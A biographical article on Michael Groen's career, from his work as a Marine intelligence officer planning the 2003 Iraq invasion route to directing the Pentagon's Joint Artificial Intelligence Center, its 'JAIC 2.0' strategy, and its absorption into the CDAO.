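# Michael Groen: from Marine intelligence officer to director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

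## Marine intelligence, the Joint Staff and the NSA, 1986 to 2020

Michael S. Groen is a retired United States Marine Corps lieutenant general. He spent most of his thirty-six-year career in military intelligence and finished it as director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). The Pentagon set up the JAIC in June 2018 to speed the armed forces' adoption of artificial intelligence, and the larger Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office absorbed it in 2022.

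Groen grew up in Michigan and graduated in 1986 from Calvin College in Grand Rapids with a bachelor's degree in engineering. His official biography, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's *Lieutenant General Michael S. Groen* of October 2020, also lists master's degrees in systems management, from the University of Southern California, and in electrical engineering and applied physics, from the Naval Postgraduate School. Early in his career he served at sea with the 31st Marine Expeditionary Unit and with aviation units in the United States and Okinawa. He had joined the 1st Marine Division, in California, by August 2002, when the division's own history places him, as a lieutenant colonel, on the team planning the invasion of Iraq. The biography incorrectly dates his arrival to 2003.

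Groen wrote that history himself. *With the 1st Marine Division in Iraq, 2003* (Groen, 2006) follows the model of two earlier unit histories, *The Old Breed*, from the end of the Second World War, and *The New Breed*, from the years of the Korean War, in which the people who fought a campaign also narrate it. Twenty-six other officers contributed, and Major General James Mattis, who commanded the division, signed the preface with him. The two men call the book, among other things, "a monument to our men", and it portrays the Marines as brave throughout, the Iraqi irregulars as thugs, and higher headquarters mostly as an obstacle. This makes it a poor guide to whether the campaign was well conceived. It is much better on what the planners knew in a given week, because it gives names and dates and often specifies which sensor supplied the information.

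### What a division's intelligence officer does

A Marine division's senior intelligence officer is its G-2. In 2003 the 1st Marine Division had some 20,000 Marines and sailors and 8,000 vehicles, and its commander had to decide where to send them on the strength of what the G-2 told him about the enemy and the ground. Groen was deputy to the G-2, Colonel Howcroft, during the invasion, and took over the senior post in 2004. (The notes to TheMilVet Podcast's *AI, Warfighting, and What's Next* give him the senior title for the whole period under Mattis, which the official biography contradicts.)

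The section was rarely short of reports, but the staff had to condense information from a great many sources fast enough for a division that meant to keep moving. Groen says they judged themselves by whether useful, synthesized intelligence reached the commanders quickly.

In September 2002 the division assigned each Iraqi corps and division commander it expected to face to a staff officer, who studied the commander's birthplace, tribe, schooling and career. Groen acknowledges that this work is hard to evaluate. Saddam Hussein's Iraq published almost nothing about its generals, and many of the units under study dispersed on contact. A former Iraqi general living in the United States briefed the staff and predicted that the army would collapse quickly if anyone confronted it directly. He was right, but the planners had no way to know it, and they treated his view as one of several scenarios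 and as a possible attempt to influence them.

The G-2 section found that seizing every important pumping station and plant in the southern oilfields would take the whole division, so it worked with higher headquarters to cut the list of targets to the few that mattered most.

### The unfinished highway

The best-documented case of Groen's section changing a decision concerns the Marines' route through Iraq. Through 2002 the Marines planned to attack east of the Army's V Corps, which had the main task of taking Baghdad. Their chief target was the Baghdad Division of the Republican Guard, Saddam's better-equipped and more loyal force, which held the town of Al Kut on the Tigris. The obvious route there was Highway 7, which ran north from An Nasiriyah on the Euphrates.

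The Iraqis expected an attack on that road, and canals and irrigation ditches hemmed it in, so the division would have to fight its way north in a single column. Planners counted more than 220 bridges and culverts along the route, any of which could hide an ambush. Groen calls this "an unacceptable scheme of maneuver".

Terrain experts repeatedly told the division that vehicles could not leave the highway. The planners then asked the Marine Corps Intelligence Activity, the service's analysis center, for a "route finding" study instead of the usual mobility analysis, which assesses whether ground will bear traffic. For the new study, the analysts assumed that a way through existed and looked for it. They found three bypasses made up of canal roads, farm tracks and short stretches of open country. Each had at least 55 crossings of its own, and none would carry large supply convoys. For several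 months this was the best plan available.

Highway 1, a half-built expressway meant to join Baghdad and Basra, lay to the west in the Army's zone. In the summer of 2002, the division had asked to use it, but the headquarters in charge of all coalition ground forces had refused. On 9 February 2003, less than six weeks before the invasion, that headquarters reversed itself and asked whether the Marines would take the road. The Army had concentrated its forces further west and would no longer need it, which left an open flank that someone had to cover.

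Nobody knew whether an unfinished highway could carry a division. Two sergeants, David Auwen and Christopher Cloutier, and a lance corporal, Marcellus Moore, studied the question for the G-2. They combined radar tracks of moving vehicles from JSTARS surveillance aircraft, recent photographs from U-2 spy planes, reports from human sources, and maps. Iraqi civilians were already driving on the route. Large sections were paved, the roadbed looked firm enough for military vehicles, and engineers could improve it for heavy supply traffic. The division requested the corridor on the G-2's recommendation and got it. The planners briefed Mattis on 11 February.

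He already hoped to give each of his three regimental commanders a separate route, and the road would help him do that. Spreading the force out would also make it less vulnerable to chemical weapons. North of Ad Diwaniyah, the Iraqis had turned a stretch of the highway into an airstrip, called Hantush, where KC-130 transport aircraft could deliver fuel just before the division reached the Tigris.

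A second analysis made the case much stronger. The division's intelligence planner plotted how far the artillery in Baghdad's outer defenses could reach. One Republican Guard division had pulled in close to the Diyala river, east of the capital. The Baghdad Division had dug in at Al Kut, facing mainly east and south. A gap of about 50 kilometers lay between the areas their guns covered, and Highway 27, a narrow paved road, ran through it from Hantush to a bridge over the Tigris at An Numaniyah. Groen does not name the planner, but he held that job himself alongside the deputy's post, so he is probably being modest about his own work.

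Under the new plan, one regiment would attack up Highway 7, where the Iraqis expected the Americans, to hold the Baghdad Division's attention. A second regiment would drive up Highway 1 as if heading straight for the capital, then turn northeast onto Highway 27 and seize crossings over the Tigris. The third would pass through the second and attack Al Kut from the west, behind the prepared defenses. A battalion of light armored vehicles would continue north past the turn to keep up the pretense of an advance on the capital.

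*What Intelligence Owes Marines in the Fight*, a podcast episode (Groen and Sampson, 2026), gives a short version in which analysis of the highway persuaded Mattis to change his plan. The book's account is less tidy and more believable. The section had wanted the road for months, but it was unavailable until another headquarters changed its mind. The planners were, in Groen's word, "dumbstruck" at their luck. The three analysts contributed a confident answer within two days, which the division could give only because it had already worked so hard on the alternatives.

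Most of the analysis proved correct. The leading battalion started up Highway 1 on 23 March and fought off an ambush that night, with one Marine slightly wounded. More than two-thirds of the division followed over the next two days, much of it through a sandstorm. On 27 March the lead regiment took the Hantush airstrip. Less than three hours later it received orders to give up the airstrip and pull back because the senior land commander wanted the supply lines behind it secured first. The Marine Corps Association's *Implications From Operation IRAQI FREEDOM for the Marine Corps*, a separate account from the service's professional journal, agrees on the turn at Highway 27 and on the halt. It calls the pause unfortunate and the danger to the supply lines overblown.

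The halt put the planners' judgment at risk because the Iraqis could close the gap in their defensive line before the attack resumed. They began to shift artillery and troops into it, and coalition aircraft bombed them as they moved. When the attack resumed on 31 March, the gap was still there. The armored battalion feinted north and the lead regiment turned. On 1 April the regiment took the bridge over the last canal before the Tigris. By then the division's intelligence staff estimated that the Baghdad Division had lost 80 percent of its major weapons. According to Groen, the Marines used the gap to cross the river quickly and with very few casualties. They then took Baghdad with the Army's 3d Infantry Division.

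The road was worse than the study implied. Rain turned its edges to muck, and trucks slid off the construction track beside it and rolled. Nobody controlled Highway 8, further west in the Army's zone, and Iraqi irregulars used it to raid the Marines' flank. The section had assessed the ground and the formal defenses well, but it misjudged the irregulars more seriously than the road. The staff had spent months studying the generals and guns of the regular divisions, yet most of the hard fighting between the two rivers came from the Fedayeen, a paramilitary force loyal to Saddam, whose stand at An Nasiriyah surprised some of the Americans.

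### Who should own the sensors

One lesson Groen drew from the campaign concerned who controls intelligence collection. The Pioneer, a small unmanned aircraft, and the Navy's P-3 patrol plane flew in direct support of the division, so its staff could direct them to whatever it needed to see. The night before the advance on An Numaniyah, the staff used a Pioneer to find fighters camped in a palm grove by the bridge and guided strikes onto them. For nearly all other collection, the staff had to apply to what Groen calls "a cumbersome collections bureaucracy", with little success.

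Groen gives an example from Ad Diwaniyah, where a frightened resident told a Marine team that hundreds of Fedayeen were gathering in the town's stadium. The G-2 confirmed this with a Pioneer drone. But the stadium was in the Army's zone, so the strike request went up to the Marines' higher headquarters, across to the land headquarters and down to V Corps. V Corps flew its own drone over the stadium before handing the target to the Air Force. The strike reportedly killed dozens of fighters. Groen complained that a process this slow could work only against a large target that stayed put.

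Groen went back to Iraq in 2004 as the division's G-2. In April 2005 the *Marine Corps Gazette* published his article "The Tactical Fusion Center". A fusion center is a cell where analysts combine intercepted signals, imagery and reports from human sources into a single picture, so that a commander does not have to collect them from separate offices. His "Blue Diamond Intelligence", which appears in a Marine Corps University collection on the war, describes how the division ran its intelligence operations during the invasion. "Blue Diamond" was the division's name for itself.

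### From battalion command to the Joint Staff

After Iraq, Groen moved to US European Command as chief of intelligence planning for Europe and Africa. In 2006 he took command of the 3d Radio Battalion in Hawaii. Radio battalions are the Marines' signals intelligence units, which intercept an enemy's communications and locate the transmitters. Under Groen the battalion made its first deployment to the southern Philippines, where American forces were supporting the government's campaign against Islamist militants. He later commanded the 1st Marine Division's headquarters battalion and served as the division's chief of staff.

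From 2010 Groen worked less on intelligence and more on the purpose of the Marine Corps. After years of land war in Iraq and Afghanistan, the service wanted to rethink its role alongside the Navy. He was the first director of the Amphibious Capabilities Working Group, which reviewed the two services' relationship, doctrine and equipment, and then of the Ellis Group, a small team that developed concepts for projecting power from the sea. He then ran the Strategic Initiatives Group, which reported directly to the commandant, the head of the Marine Corps.

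In June 2013 Groen became Director of Marine Corps Intelligence, the service's senior intelligence post. His main work there was the Marine Corps Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Enterprise, a plan to make separate specialties work as one system, so that a commander would get combined intelligence from collectors in different organizations. TheMilVet Podcast's notes list the parts as signals intelligence, human intelligence, geospatial intelligence (imagery and mapping) and technical capabilities.

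It is uncertain how much of the redesign was Groen's idea. According to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's biography, he championed it. INSA's *Lt. Gen. Michael Groen, USMC (Ret.)*, a profile from a professional association for the intelligence field, more cautiously calls him "a principal" in it. Groen and Sampson describe him as advancing the vision of Vince Stewart, his predecessor as director. These accounts are consistent if Stewart supplied the concept and Groen turned it into a working program. All three come from Groen's employer or from organizations that hosted him, and none measures how well the redesign worked.

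His next post was on the Joint Staff, which serves the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer. The Joint Staff's director for intelligence is called the J-2. According to a description the Joint Chiefs of Staff published in January 2017, the J-2 is the national focal point for intelligence support during crises and for the Defense Department's warnings of a coming attack. The office also handles the intelligence needs of the regional commands and coordinates the doctrine that all the services share.

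Sources disagree about when Groen was the Joint Staff's director for intelligence (J-2). His official biography gives "2018/2019" and adds, without a date, that he also served as vice J-2. Another account dates his directorship from July 2017, when he was promoted to major general, to 2019. In January 2017 the Joint Staff listed other officers as director and vice director, so he held neither post then. According to the United States Geospatial Intelligence Foundation's biography *LtGen Dimitri Henry*, Henry became Director of Marine Corps Intelligence on 20 July 2017. That fits Groen leaving that post the same month, though one list of directors ends his tenure in 2016. Groen most likely joined the Joint Staff as vice J-2 in July 2017 and became director in 2018. The account that makes him director from July 2017 leaves no time for him to have been vice J-2, and the JAIC published the 2018/2019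 dates while he was running it.

In 2019 Groen became deputy chief of computer network operations at the National Security Agency, which collects foreign signals intelligence. According to his Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) biography, the organization he led there did computer network exploitation, which means getting into other people's networks to gather intelligence. He stayed until his appointment to the JAIC, which he took over on 1 October 2020.

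## Running the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, 2020 to 2022

When Groen took over the center in October 2020, it was a little over two years old and had spent most of that time building its own AI products. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the Pentagon used the founding memo to put the center under the department's chief information officer and have it coordinate every AI project costing more than $15 million a year. The center also had to run several "National Mission Initiatives", large projects on problems the military services shared. The early ones covered equipment maintenance, disaster relief, the health of troops and the department's business processes.

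Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan was the center's first director. He told a Senate subcommittee in March 2019 that he had held the job for a little over two months (*Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*). The center began with low-stakes work, such as a computer vision tool for tracking wildfires, which it later handed to the National Guard. Dana Deasy, the chief information officer, said in MilitarySpot's *Joint AI Center Has Substantially Grown To Aid The Warfighter* (2020) that the center chose such work because a new organization needed projects that would show it was quick and had the talent to produce something useful. Nand Mulchandani, the chief technology officer, told *National Defense* magazine that these had been "starter AI projects". By then its flagship project was an effort to help the services fight together.

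Shanahan retired at the start of June 2020. Mulchandani became acting director on 2 June, and Groen, then a major general, was nominated on 14 September, according to a list of announcements kept by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which later replaced the JAIC. The Senate confirmed Groen by voice vote later that month. He took charge as a lieutenant general, and Mulchandani returned to his role as chief technology officer.

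Groen inherited much of the program he called "JAIC 2.0". In May 2020, Shanahan had said the center would need the power to do its own buying within two years, and in June, members of the House proposed moving it directly under the deputy secretary of defense. In August, while Mulchandani led the center, the Pentagon awarded a $106 million contract for its shared software platform. Groen's main contribution was to make this supporting work the center's primary business.

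### JAIC 2.0

Groen described the change in a series of appearances in November 2020, beginning on 6 November with *Enabling the 21st Century Operator* (2020), an online event hosted by CSIS, a Washington think tank. He said the center would keep making products, but "we really want to create a tide that raises all boats". FedScoop's headline, *‘JAIC 2.0’ moves away from building products*, therefore slightly overstates the change. The JAIC was still delivering maintenance software to the special operations command in December.

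Groen argued against relying on products because of what the center had learned in its first two years. Starting lots of small AI projects, he said at a technology event that month, "was not transformational in and of itself". Some of the services already used AI well, while other large organizations in the department had obvious uses for it but did not know where to begin. A tool built for one customer did not help the others. It also left each military function inside its own system, whereas Groen thought the larger gains would come from connecting them, so that intelligence, for example, fed directly into decisions about maneuver, fires and supply. At a press briefing on 24 November, MeriTalk reported, he said the department could not reach scale "without having a broader range of participants". Deasy agreed, saying that the JAIC could never do all of the Pentagon's AI work and had not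 been created to.

The center mainly offered these new participants the Joint Common Foundation, a cloud platform on which any unit could build AI software. A team would bring its data, get help cleaning and labeling it, and train a model with the platform's tools. Deasy also wanted the platform to keep a catalog of algorithms and data, so that one program could reuse another's training data. It would open with a few basic services, many of them the cloud companies' own, and add more over time. Groen said the platform was for everyone, but "especially for disadvantaged users" who had neither the computing infrastructure nor the expertise to do this themselves. According to HSToday, he also confirmed that the platform would include "soft services", software to keep users aware of the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon had adopted in February 2020.

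Testing mattered more in this scheme than it had for separate tools. If software passes data from an intelligence system to one that helps aim artillery, a mistake in the first can spread to the second. Groen wanted a way to know where data had come from and whether an algorithm had been tested satisfactorily before anyone connected it to another system.

The JAIC also offered to help other defense offices buy AI. Ordinary defense contracts suit AI badly, partly because machine learning systems keep changing after delivery and partly because of data privacy questions. The center was preparing contracts that other offices could use. Some followed the standard federal purchasing rules, and others relied on Other Transaction Authority, which lets the Pentagon make agreements outside most of those rules. In February 2021 the JAIC began preparing one such arrangement, Tradewind, with the Indiana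 Innovation Institute. It announced agreements for Navy and Space Force projects through Tradewind in March 2022. In between, it began piloting a purchasing process designed around responsible AI.

The JAIC's customers were the armed services, the defense agencies and the combatant commands (the eleven headquarters that direct American operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace). Groen wanted his staff to act as "archivists of best practice" who would ask one agency how it had solved a problem and pass the answer to another with the same problem. The center was already designed to do some of this. In January 2021 its website still described two kinds of project, those the center ran itself and those the services ran with its help on funding, data and integration.

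Two changes in the center's authority supported the plan. Congress gave it the power to do its own acquisition, and it began reporting to the deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-ranking official, instead of the chief information officer. Datar adds in a short profile, *Lt. Gen Michael Groen*, that the center also got more money and people. Groen described the JAIC as "now aligned under the deputy secretary" at a press conference on 9 April 2021, and the official beside him said Congress had put the change into the annual defense law. The Congressional Research Service therefore dates the change too late when it presents the direct line to the deputy secretary as something that came with the CDAO, which the Pentagon created in December 2021.

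### "AI ready" by 2025

That official was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense and vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which had published its final report the month before. The commission wanted the Pentagon to be "AI ready" by 2025. In Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Work explains that this meant having the foundations for widespread use of AI in place by then. To get there, he says, the department would need a steering committee of senior defense and intelligence officials to set priorities and clear obstacles, about $8 billion a year for AI research and development, and an AI team in every combatant command. The JAIC would be the department's "AI accelerator", responsible for getting applications into wide use. Work also wanted the department to set performance goals for readiness by the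 end of the 2021 fiscal year.

A reporter asked Groen which of the recommendations the Pentagon accepted. He said he could not think of any he disagreed with. He first said that about 40 were specifically military, then corrected himself to "closer to a hundred". The department was already well under way on about half of them, "maybe a little bit more". For others, it recognized the problem but had no plan yet because it lacked the capacity. It had not considered the rest before.

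The estimate was his own, and he did not list the recommendations he was counting. He named shared infrastructure, ethics and training among the areas where the center agreed most closely with the commission. He said the AI community could only advocate for the recommendations on how to organize the department and rank its priorities, and that others would decide. Work cared most about those recommendations. He also warned against adopting only some of the report's measures, because the commission believed they would work only together. If the commission was right, the Pentagon could make progress on half of the list and still be much less than halfway to being ready.

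The two men had also started with different ideas of what the JAIC should be. Work had once argued for something like the Navy's nuclear reactor program, in which a central office picks the people in charge and sets standards that nobody else may change. Groen's center had no such power and did not publicly seek it. Groen spoke approvingly of "1,000 flowers blooming" across the services. Work told the press conference that he now preferred the commission's model, although that too relied on firm direction from the top, with extra resources for offices that followed it and penalties for those that did not.

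Groen was not satisfied with the pace either. He said he sometimes lay awake at night wondering whether JAIC 2.0 was enough, and concluded it was not. One reason, according to FedScoop's *Six months into JAIC 2.0, DOD still needs to move faster*, was that people who wanted to write AI software still had to choose among a patchwork of platforms, including the Air Force's Platform One, on cloud systems with their own rules for approving software. The Joint Common Foundation had become one of several such environments. Groen now proposed to link these environments so that they would share data, algorithms and security approvals, and then to build a second network on which commands could run the finished software in daily operations.

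### The Global Information Dominance Experiments

Groen told the April press conference that the combatant commanders had "caught a glimpse of what the future might look like" in a series of exercises and were eager for more. The best known are the Global Information Dominance Experiments, four of which took place in 2020 and 2021. They tested whether commands around the world could pool their data, use software to spot signs of an attack earlier, and agree on a response while they could still deter it.

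The JAIC was a partner in the Global Information Dominance Experiments but did not run them. NORAD and U.S. Northern Command, which are responsible for defending North America, led the third experiment together with the other combatant commands from 8 to 15 July 2021, according to their *NORAD, USNORTHCOM lead 3rd Global Information Dominance Experiment*. The JAIC took part alongside Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analyzing drone footage and other intelligence with AI, and an Air Force office supplied much of the money and staff.

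The center's most visible contribution was software called Matchmaker. According to The Watch (2021), a military journal, the first stage of the July experiment concerned early warning, and in the second the commands worked together on deterring an attack and moving supplies under threat. In the third, Matchmaker helped generate options for deterrence in a crisis and defense in a conflict, and real military units responded to simulated threats. The scenario involved an opponent of comparable strength and the loss of supply routes such as the Panama Canal, according to the Department of Defense (2021), and much of it was classified. Both descriptions come from the military, and neither covers how good Matchmaker's options were or how much time it saved.

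That same summer, the JAIC and the Pentagon's chief data officer started the AI and Data Accelerator, which sent small technical teams to the combatant commands. The program was close to what the NSCAI had recommended. It was probably a better test of JAIC 2.0 than the experiments, because the teams had to work with the data and networks each command already had.

### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, counted at least 685 AI projects at the Pentagon as of April 2021. Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) gives part of the breakdown by component. The Army had about 232 projects, of which 23 had become procurement programs, and the Navy had 215, of which about 39 were funded through procurement. Most of the rest were still in research and development.

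This count is weak evidence about Groen's performance. It came six months after he took over and covered the whole department, so most of the projects must have started without him. It does support his diagnosis, since the Pentagon had many AI projects but only about one in ten of the Army's had reached procurement.

A second audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), was published on 30 March 2022, near the end of Groen's time as director, and is more critical of the department. The Pentagon had not issued guidance clearly defining who was responsible for what in AI. None of its nine AI strategies and plans fully described the resources needed or the risks of adopting the technology, as HSToday reported. Its inventory of AI projects left out classified work, which officials promised to add in later phases, but they had no overall plan with requirements and milestones for doing so. GAO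 made seven recommendations. Some of these faults predated Groen, and others were beyond his power to correct. But the Pentagon had told the JAIC in 2018 to coordinate its larger AI projects, and nearly four years later the department still had neither a full list of them nor a clear division of labor.

Groen blamed institutions more than technology. Waterman (2021) reported in *JAIC Chief* that Groen saw culture and process as the biggest barriers to meeting the 2025 target. The following month, Groen called institutional change the hardest part of any transformation. In May 2022 he still described new technology running into "legacy processes, legacy organizations and legacy technology", and said that many of the rules would have to change. The audits support his account of the organizational confusion. The explanation was also convenient for him as head of the center, because its method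 depended on other offices wanting its help.

### Absorption into the CDAO

On 8 December 2021 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the CDAO to succeed the JAIC. The new office combined the JAIC, the chief data officer, the Defense Digital Service (a team of software engineers) and Advana, a data platform that had begun in the comptroller's office. It started work in February 2022. In April the Pentagon named Craig Martell, who had run machine learning at the ride-hailing company Lyft, to lead it. On 1 June the office became fully operational and the JAIC ceased to exist as a separate body.

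Groen left between 19 May and 1 June 2022, in the last days of the old center, after almost twenty months as director. Summaries that end his tenure in 2021 are wrong. Federal News Network's *JAIC driving more AI capabilities to where DoD needs them* quotes him as director that November, and one list of directors gives his last day as 19 May 2022. C4ISRNET's *AI less about ‘killer robots,’ more about Pentagon transformation, Groen says*, a report on an Atlantic Council event on 25 May, still calls him the director, but it also mentions that he had recently announced his retirement on LinkedIn and describes the JAIC as something he "led for more than a year". He may have handed over on the 19th and kept the title as a courtesy, or the list may be a few days early.

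The merger can be read as a judgment against the JAIC. Thirteen months after Groen announced the center's new model, the Pentagon replaced the center and gave the top job to an outsider. Mulchandani stepped down as chief technology officer in March 2022, and the center announced two other departures the same month. A Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) commentary called the new approach "much-needed" and the center it replaced "much-touted".

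The CDAO's instructions suggest more continuity than that, because they were nearly the same as JAIC 2.0. In February 2022 the Pentagon told the new office to remove barriers to adopting AI, to provide infrastructure and services that other parts of the department could build on, and to expand selected proven tools. Mulchandani's replacement, William Streilein, stayed on as the CDAO's chief technology officer, and the new office later took over the Global Information Dominance Experiments. Groen had said in April 2021 that all AI work depended on good data and networks, and the merger put the JAIC in the same organization as the chief data officer.

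This evidence suggests that the plan outlasted the center because the center lacked the authority to carry it out. The JAIC could offer a platform and advice, but much of the data its customers needed belonged to offices that did not answer to it. The CDAO had the same problem for years. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave any office that refused the CDAO's request for data seven days to justify the refusal.

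In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO from the deputy secretary's direct supervision to that of the under secretary for research and engineering, which the Congressional Research Service calls "an effective demotion". Shanahan said the move signaled to the force that AI was not a priority. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting principal deputy, disagreed, saying in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it let the office work much more quickly. Groen responded to the further reorganization of January 2026 by saying he looked forward to the day the Pentagon would "stop writing org charts and start writing code".

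The office has since changed its name as well. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) dates the change to 13 November 2026. The change followed an order from President Trump that federal agencies call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The office's programs and partnerships continue as before, including the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for command and intelligence. Vincent (2026) found in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's redesigned website named only its head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy, and that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven.

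## What he argued about AI in war while in office

As director, Groen had to persuade reporters, contractors and other officers that military AI was worth reorganizing the Pentagon for. He made his case most fully at a press conference with Robert Work on 9 April 2021, which Rev transcribed. He added to it at a briefing that June and at an Atlantic Council event in May 2022, as he was leaving the job.

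### Architecture before applications

Groen adapted a saying among officers that amateurs study tactics and professionals study logistics. In his version, "amateurs talk about applications and professionals talk about architectures and networks". An application is a single tool, such as a program that recognizes faces. The architecture is what many such tools need to work together, including shared data, networks to carry it and common security rules. He wanted the Pentagon to discuss these foundations "in the same conversation" as its ships and aircraft, because new weapons would depend on them.

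A month before the tenth anniversary of the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, Tony Capaccio of Bloomberg asked Groen how AI might have helped with it. Capaccio suggested facial recognition, tracking movement around the compound, and calculating the height and thickness of its walls. Groen said he could not speak to that raid in particular. Instead of discussing those suggestions, he worked backward from the objective of any military operation.

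Troops at the objective need warning of immediate danger. One step back, their commander needs to know what is happening over a wider area. The armed forces color-code the people there as red (the enemy), blue (their own side), green (local partners) and white (civilians). The commander also needs to know which blue units are ready and available. Groen said AI could work through all this data much better than a person could. Further back, planners have to time the arrival, coordinate with neighboring units, and keep their fire safe and aimed at good targets. They also need weather data that every program can use, and models of how threatening forces and local populations behave. Behind the planners are the people who run simulations, move supplies and service helicopters before a part fails. Groen ended with "the back office of the Pentagon", which handles financial records and inventory.

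This is a sensible account of what a raid depends on, but it does not really answer the question. Groen did not name anything about the 2011 raid that would have gone differently, and his list would fit almost any operation. Work gave a better answer. He admitted that his understanding came from the film *Zero Dark Thirty*, but he thought the hard problem was that nobody could be sure bin Laden was in the compound. Software that searched huge amounts of social media and other data, he thought, might have settled the question. His model was Bellingcat, a group of online investigators who used public photographs to trace the missile launcher that shot down an airliner over Ukraine. He doubted that AI would have made much difference to the raiding force itself. Work went too far in saying that analysts could have been "100% certain", since a man in hiding tries to avoid being photographed, unlike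 a launcher on public roads.

A better example from Groen's own war is the strike on the stadium at Ad Diwaniyah. It was slow because the request had to pass through three other headquarters, a delay that a better camera would not have shortened. A network that showed all of them the same picture might have helped, although part of the delay came from V Corps's caution in checking the target for itself.

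In ExecutiveGov's *Lt. Gen. Michael Groen Says DOD Must Avoid AI Obsolescence*, Groen also says he could walk into the Pentagon's parking lot, turn on his iPhone and get whatever services he wanted, but "I can't do any of that on a defense network". He called the department's own obsolescence its biggest competitive threat. At a symposium in June 2021, Mulchandani, his chief technology officer, said that with the right foundation in place, deploying AI would be "dramatically easier and cheaper", according to the center's *2021 DoD AI Symposium* (2021).

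Maven grew from a single application for drone footage into a platform for the whole department, which suggests that the architecture does not have to come first. A useful tool can give people a reason to build the architecture around it, though Groen had good grounds for thinking that isolated tools would achieve little.

### China and the $16 trillion forecast

Groen's main reason for urgency was China, whose government had declared that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. "You know, to a Marine, that's danger close," he told an industry audience, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOD Should Accelerate Efforts to Integrate AI Into Operations*. Troops say "danger close" when they call for fire so near their own position that it might hit them.

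He began the April press conference by saying that forecasters expected "a $16 trillion AI economy in the next 10 years", with gains of up to 26 percent of GDP for China and 15 percent for the United States. He pointed out that those 10 years would end at about the same time as China's target date. He argued that the United States therefore had to compete in this market and then turn its economic strength into military strength.

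Groen named no source, but his figures closely match those in *Sizing the prize* (2017), a forecast by the consulting firm PwC. It estimates that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030, with gains of 26.1 percent of GDP for China and 14.5 percent for North America as a whole. PwC launched it at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian, China (World Economic Forum, 2017).

PwC's $15.7 trillion is the amount it expected AI to add to the world's output in 2030, not the size of an AI market. It expected more than half of the gains up to then to come from higher labor productivity. A Chinese hospital that used AI to diagnose patients faster would add to the total without taking anything from an American company. The forecast is therefore a reason to adopt AI but weak evidence of a contest with China, because China could gain its share without any loss to the United States.

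The military half of Groen's argument was stronger. He said that China's universities, start-ups and state-owned firms passed new technology directly to its armed forces, without accountability or transparency. He thought China was better organized and the United States more innovative. His view that the United States needed to become better organized without losing its inventiveness also supported the case for his own center.

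When a reporter asked whether AI would help China become more than a regional power, Groen replied that China was exporting autonomous systems to countries with "some pretty ugly conflicts", and doing so with "no ethical baseline, no sets of controls, no transparency". This is a serious accusation, but he named no buyer, weapon or war that would let anyone check it. His audience also could not tell whether he meant drones that follow a set route or weapons that choose their own targets, since "autonomous system" can mean either.

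The same reporter had understood Work to say that China was far ahead, and Work corrected him, saying "we do not believe China is ahead right now in AI". The NSCAI, the commission Work helped lead, had divided AI into six parts. It judged that the United States led in talent, hardware and algorithms, and China in data, applications and integration. It put the United States ahead overall because it considered the first three the most important. Work also took China's 2030 target as an admission that it was not yet ahead.

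He thought the United States could lose its lead, and that China might catch up in algorithms within five to ten years. If China seized Taiwan and the chip factories there, he said, the United States could go from two generations ahead in hardware to two behind.

When another reporter asked whether the United States was about two years ahead, as the commission's chairman, Eric Schmidt, had estimated, Groen declined to give a figure and said that any lead was very hard to measure. That was wise, because officials' estimates have varied widely. In October 2021 the *Financial Times* quoted a former Pentagon software chief as saying that the United States had already lost. An Atlantic Council paper cites that view but does not share it. In January 2026 the Pentagon, now calling itself the Department of War, promised to "extend our lead in military AI deployment" in *War Department Launches AI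 Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*. Less than five years earlier, Work had put China slightly ahead in fielding applications at scale. The 2026 claim comes from a press release and may be partly promotional.

### Decision support and weapons

On 24 June 2021 Groen held another Pentagon briefing, with the JAIC's heads of testing and of responsible AI. He said the armed services developed or led most of the AI that ran specific systems, while the JAIC concentrated on decision support, or "teeing up good decisions for commanders", as Defense Daily reported. He thought decision support suited the maturity of the technology and called it the most significant application of AI. His examples included moving supplies, finding patterns in past events, and working out how weather and terrain would affect a maneuver, which his section had done by hand in 2003.

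He was still making this argument at the Atlantic Council in May 2022. People in the department did talk about killer robots, he said, but "I think the reality is much more mundane". He compared AI to a car, saying that AI extends what a person can do with information as a car extends what a person can do physically. The Pentagon's own projects were consistent with his view. C4ISRNET noted that only a handful of the unclassified AI projects auditors had counted were for major weapons systems.

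Even "mundane" uses of AI can have high stakes. Decision-support software may suggest where to send fuel, but it may also suggest what to bomb. In either case, the commander may have to rely on data that he has no time to check. In October 2021, Groen told a cybersecurity conference that commanders who used AI would need to understand its limits, according to the 960th Cyberspace Wing, an Air Force Reserve unit.

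### The rules on human judgment

The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, issued in February 2020, cover decision support as well as weapons. Scharre (2023) reprints them in full in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. "Responsible" means people must use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for what the AI does. "Equitable" means the department takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias. "Traceable" means staff understand how a system works and can audit its data and design. A "reliable" system must have clearly defined uses and be tested within those uses throughout its life. A "governable" system must have safeguards that detect unintended consequences, and people must be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

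Groen called the principles "a rock solid ethical baseline", and part of the JAIC's job was to see that the services followed them. The principles give a good deal of guidance on how to build and test a system, but none rules out any particular use.

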